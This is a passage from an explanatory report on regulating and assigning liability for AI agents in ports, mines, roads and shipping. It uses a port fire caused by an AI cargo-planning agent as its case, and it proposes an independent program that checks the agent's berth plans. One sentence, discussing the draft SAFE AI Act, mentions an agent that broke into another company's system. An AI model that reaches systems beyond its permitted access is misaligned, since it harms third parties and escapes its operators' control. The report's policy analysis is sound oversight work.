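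The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, though those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

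Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether this is enough. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want a new AI liability law, after the Commission withdrew its earlier proposal in 2025. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. This argument is unconvincing for the port fire, because the Act probably doesn't cover the agent and wouldn't compensate the victims if it did. A better argument for waiting is that nobody has yet seen how the new product liability rules work.

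### Cybersecurity rules and AI guidance

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers medium-sized and large port managers, companies that operate equipment in ports, and shipping companies. They must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and their senior managers can be held liable for failures. EU countries had until October 2024 to pass national laws implementing the directive, but many passed them late.

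The US Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule took effect in July 2025 and covers American-flagged ships and regulated port facilities. Their operators already have to report serious cyber incidents and train their staff. They have until July 2027 to appoint a cybersecurity officer and submit a security plan for approval.

Both sets of rules would cover ransomware like the attack on Nagoya, but they don't fit the fire well, because nobody broke into the agent and it ran as installed. A terminal could meet every cybersecurity requirement and still use a planner with no separation rule.

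In December 2025, American, Australian and allied cybersecurity agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety, design systems to fail safely, and not let language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, but lawyers for injured dockworkers could cite it as evidence of what a careful terminal operator would have done.

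Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mining, published in 2015, has a similar role. Mine operators have a binding duty to protect people, and the code describes ways to fulfil it. Under the state's current safety law, courts can use an approved code as evidence of what an operator should have known, but an operator can choose another method that is at least as safe. This flexibility suits changing technology, but it leaves operators to make difficult judgements, such as how much rain makes it unsafe to continue.

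### Driverless trucks and American drafts

American states have partly avoided the responsibility gap on roads by naming the responsible party in advance. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. Since 2026, Texas has also required companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, which it grants largely on the companies' own statements that they meet its conditions. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. The Teamsters union is challenging the state's new heavy-truck rules in court. A port authority could similarly state in its contracts who is responsible for each berth plan.

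The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This would clearly cover an agent that broke into another company's system. It is less clear that it would cover a bad berth plan, because the agent was doing the job it had been given. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

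Two rival bills are not law either. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and its July version, since revised, placed the lightest duties on companies that only use other companies' AI. Those companies would include terminal operators.

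Existing rules for model developers mostly concern managing risk rather than paying for harm. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking the most serious risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents but creates no new liability for harm, according to the California State Senate.

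### What incident reports leave out

| Setting | Main reporting duty | What the public usually sees | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines in Western Australia | Serious injuries and dangerous incidents, to the state regulator | Summaries of selected cases | The mine, the company and hours driven |
| American roads | Crashes involving automated driving, to the federal road-safety regulator | A list of crashes, partly redacted | Miles driven, and stoppages without a crash |
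| Ships | Accidents, to the country where the ship is registered | Investigations of the most serious cases | Most near misses and human takeovers |
| Ports | Major cyber incidents and serious injuries, to separate authorities | Mostly what the operator announces | Software faults, overrides and cargo delayed |

The most useful public explanations come from mining. DMIRS published the causes of the near miss with two restarting trucks, along with the actions it required, but did not name the mine or the company. Anonymity may encourage companies to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether one company keeps having the same accident.

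NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. These go to authorities, which need not publish them, so the public and other ports may never learn which software failed or how an intruder got in.

The AI Act's reporting rules could miss some port failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A port that closes for three days and then reopens might not meet that definition. Injuries to dockworkers could, but the reporting duty for AI systems applies only to those classed as high-risk.

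Regulators could publish an anonymous record of each stoppage that gives its length and cause, the type of software, and whether a person intervened. Calculating a failure rate would also require the total hours each type of system had run. Companies could reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker exploit a flaw until they had fixed it.

### Approval first, or goals first?

The best reason to require approval before deployment is that outsiders bear much of the harm and have no say in the terminal's choice of software. A binding rule would also protect a terminal that pays for the $100,000 check from being undercut by a rival that doesn't. Some failures may happen only once in decades, so waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn about them.

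But regulators may have to decide whether to approve these systems without good evidence. Aurora's trucks have driven far fewer than the 200 million miles needed for a basic comparison of fatal crashes. Software also changes after approval, and reviewing every update could delay urgent security fixes. Approval rules can also penalise the wrong companies, as when China froze permits after the Wuhan outage and held back Baidu's competitors.

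Voluntary, goal-based rules let operators and regulators gain experience before they settle the details. The IMO takes this approach in the MASS Code for autonomous ships. Detailed rules can become outdated, as the American rule on warning triangles did for driverless trucks. But operators can ignore voluntary rules, and the least careful operators have the most reason to do so.

A goal-based rule doesn't have to be voluntary, because a law can make the goal binding and leave the method open. For the port, the law could require that no plan put incompatible cargoes within a set distance of each other, and that a program independent of the planning agent check this. The regulator would approve the checking program rather than the agent, so the terminal could replace its agent as often as it liked. An inspector could test the program on thousands of permitted and forbidden cargo combinations,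 and would have to test it again only when the program or the cargo rules changed.

Such a check would probably have prevented the fire if the ship had declared its cargo correctly. If the shipper had described the ammonium nitrate as something harmless, the program would have approved the plan too, and the shipper would be a sixth party with some responsibility for the fire.
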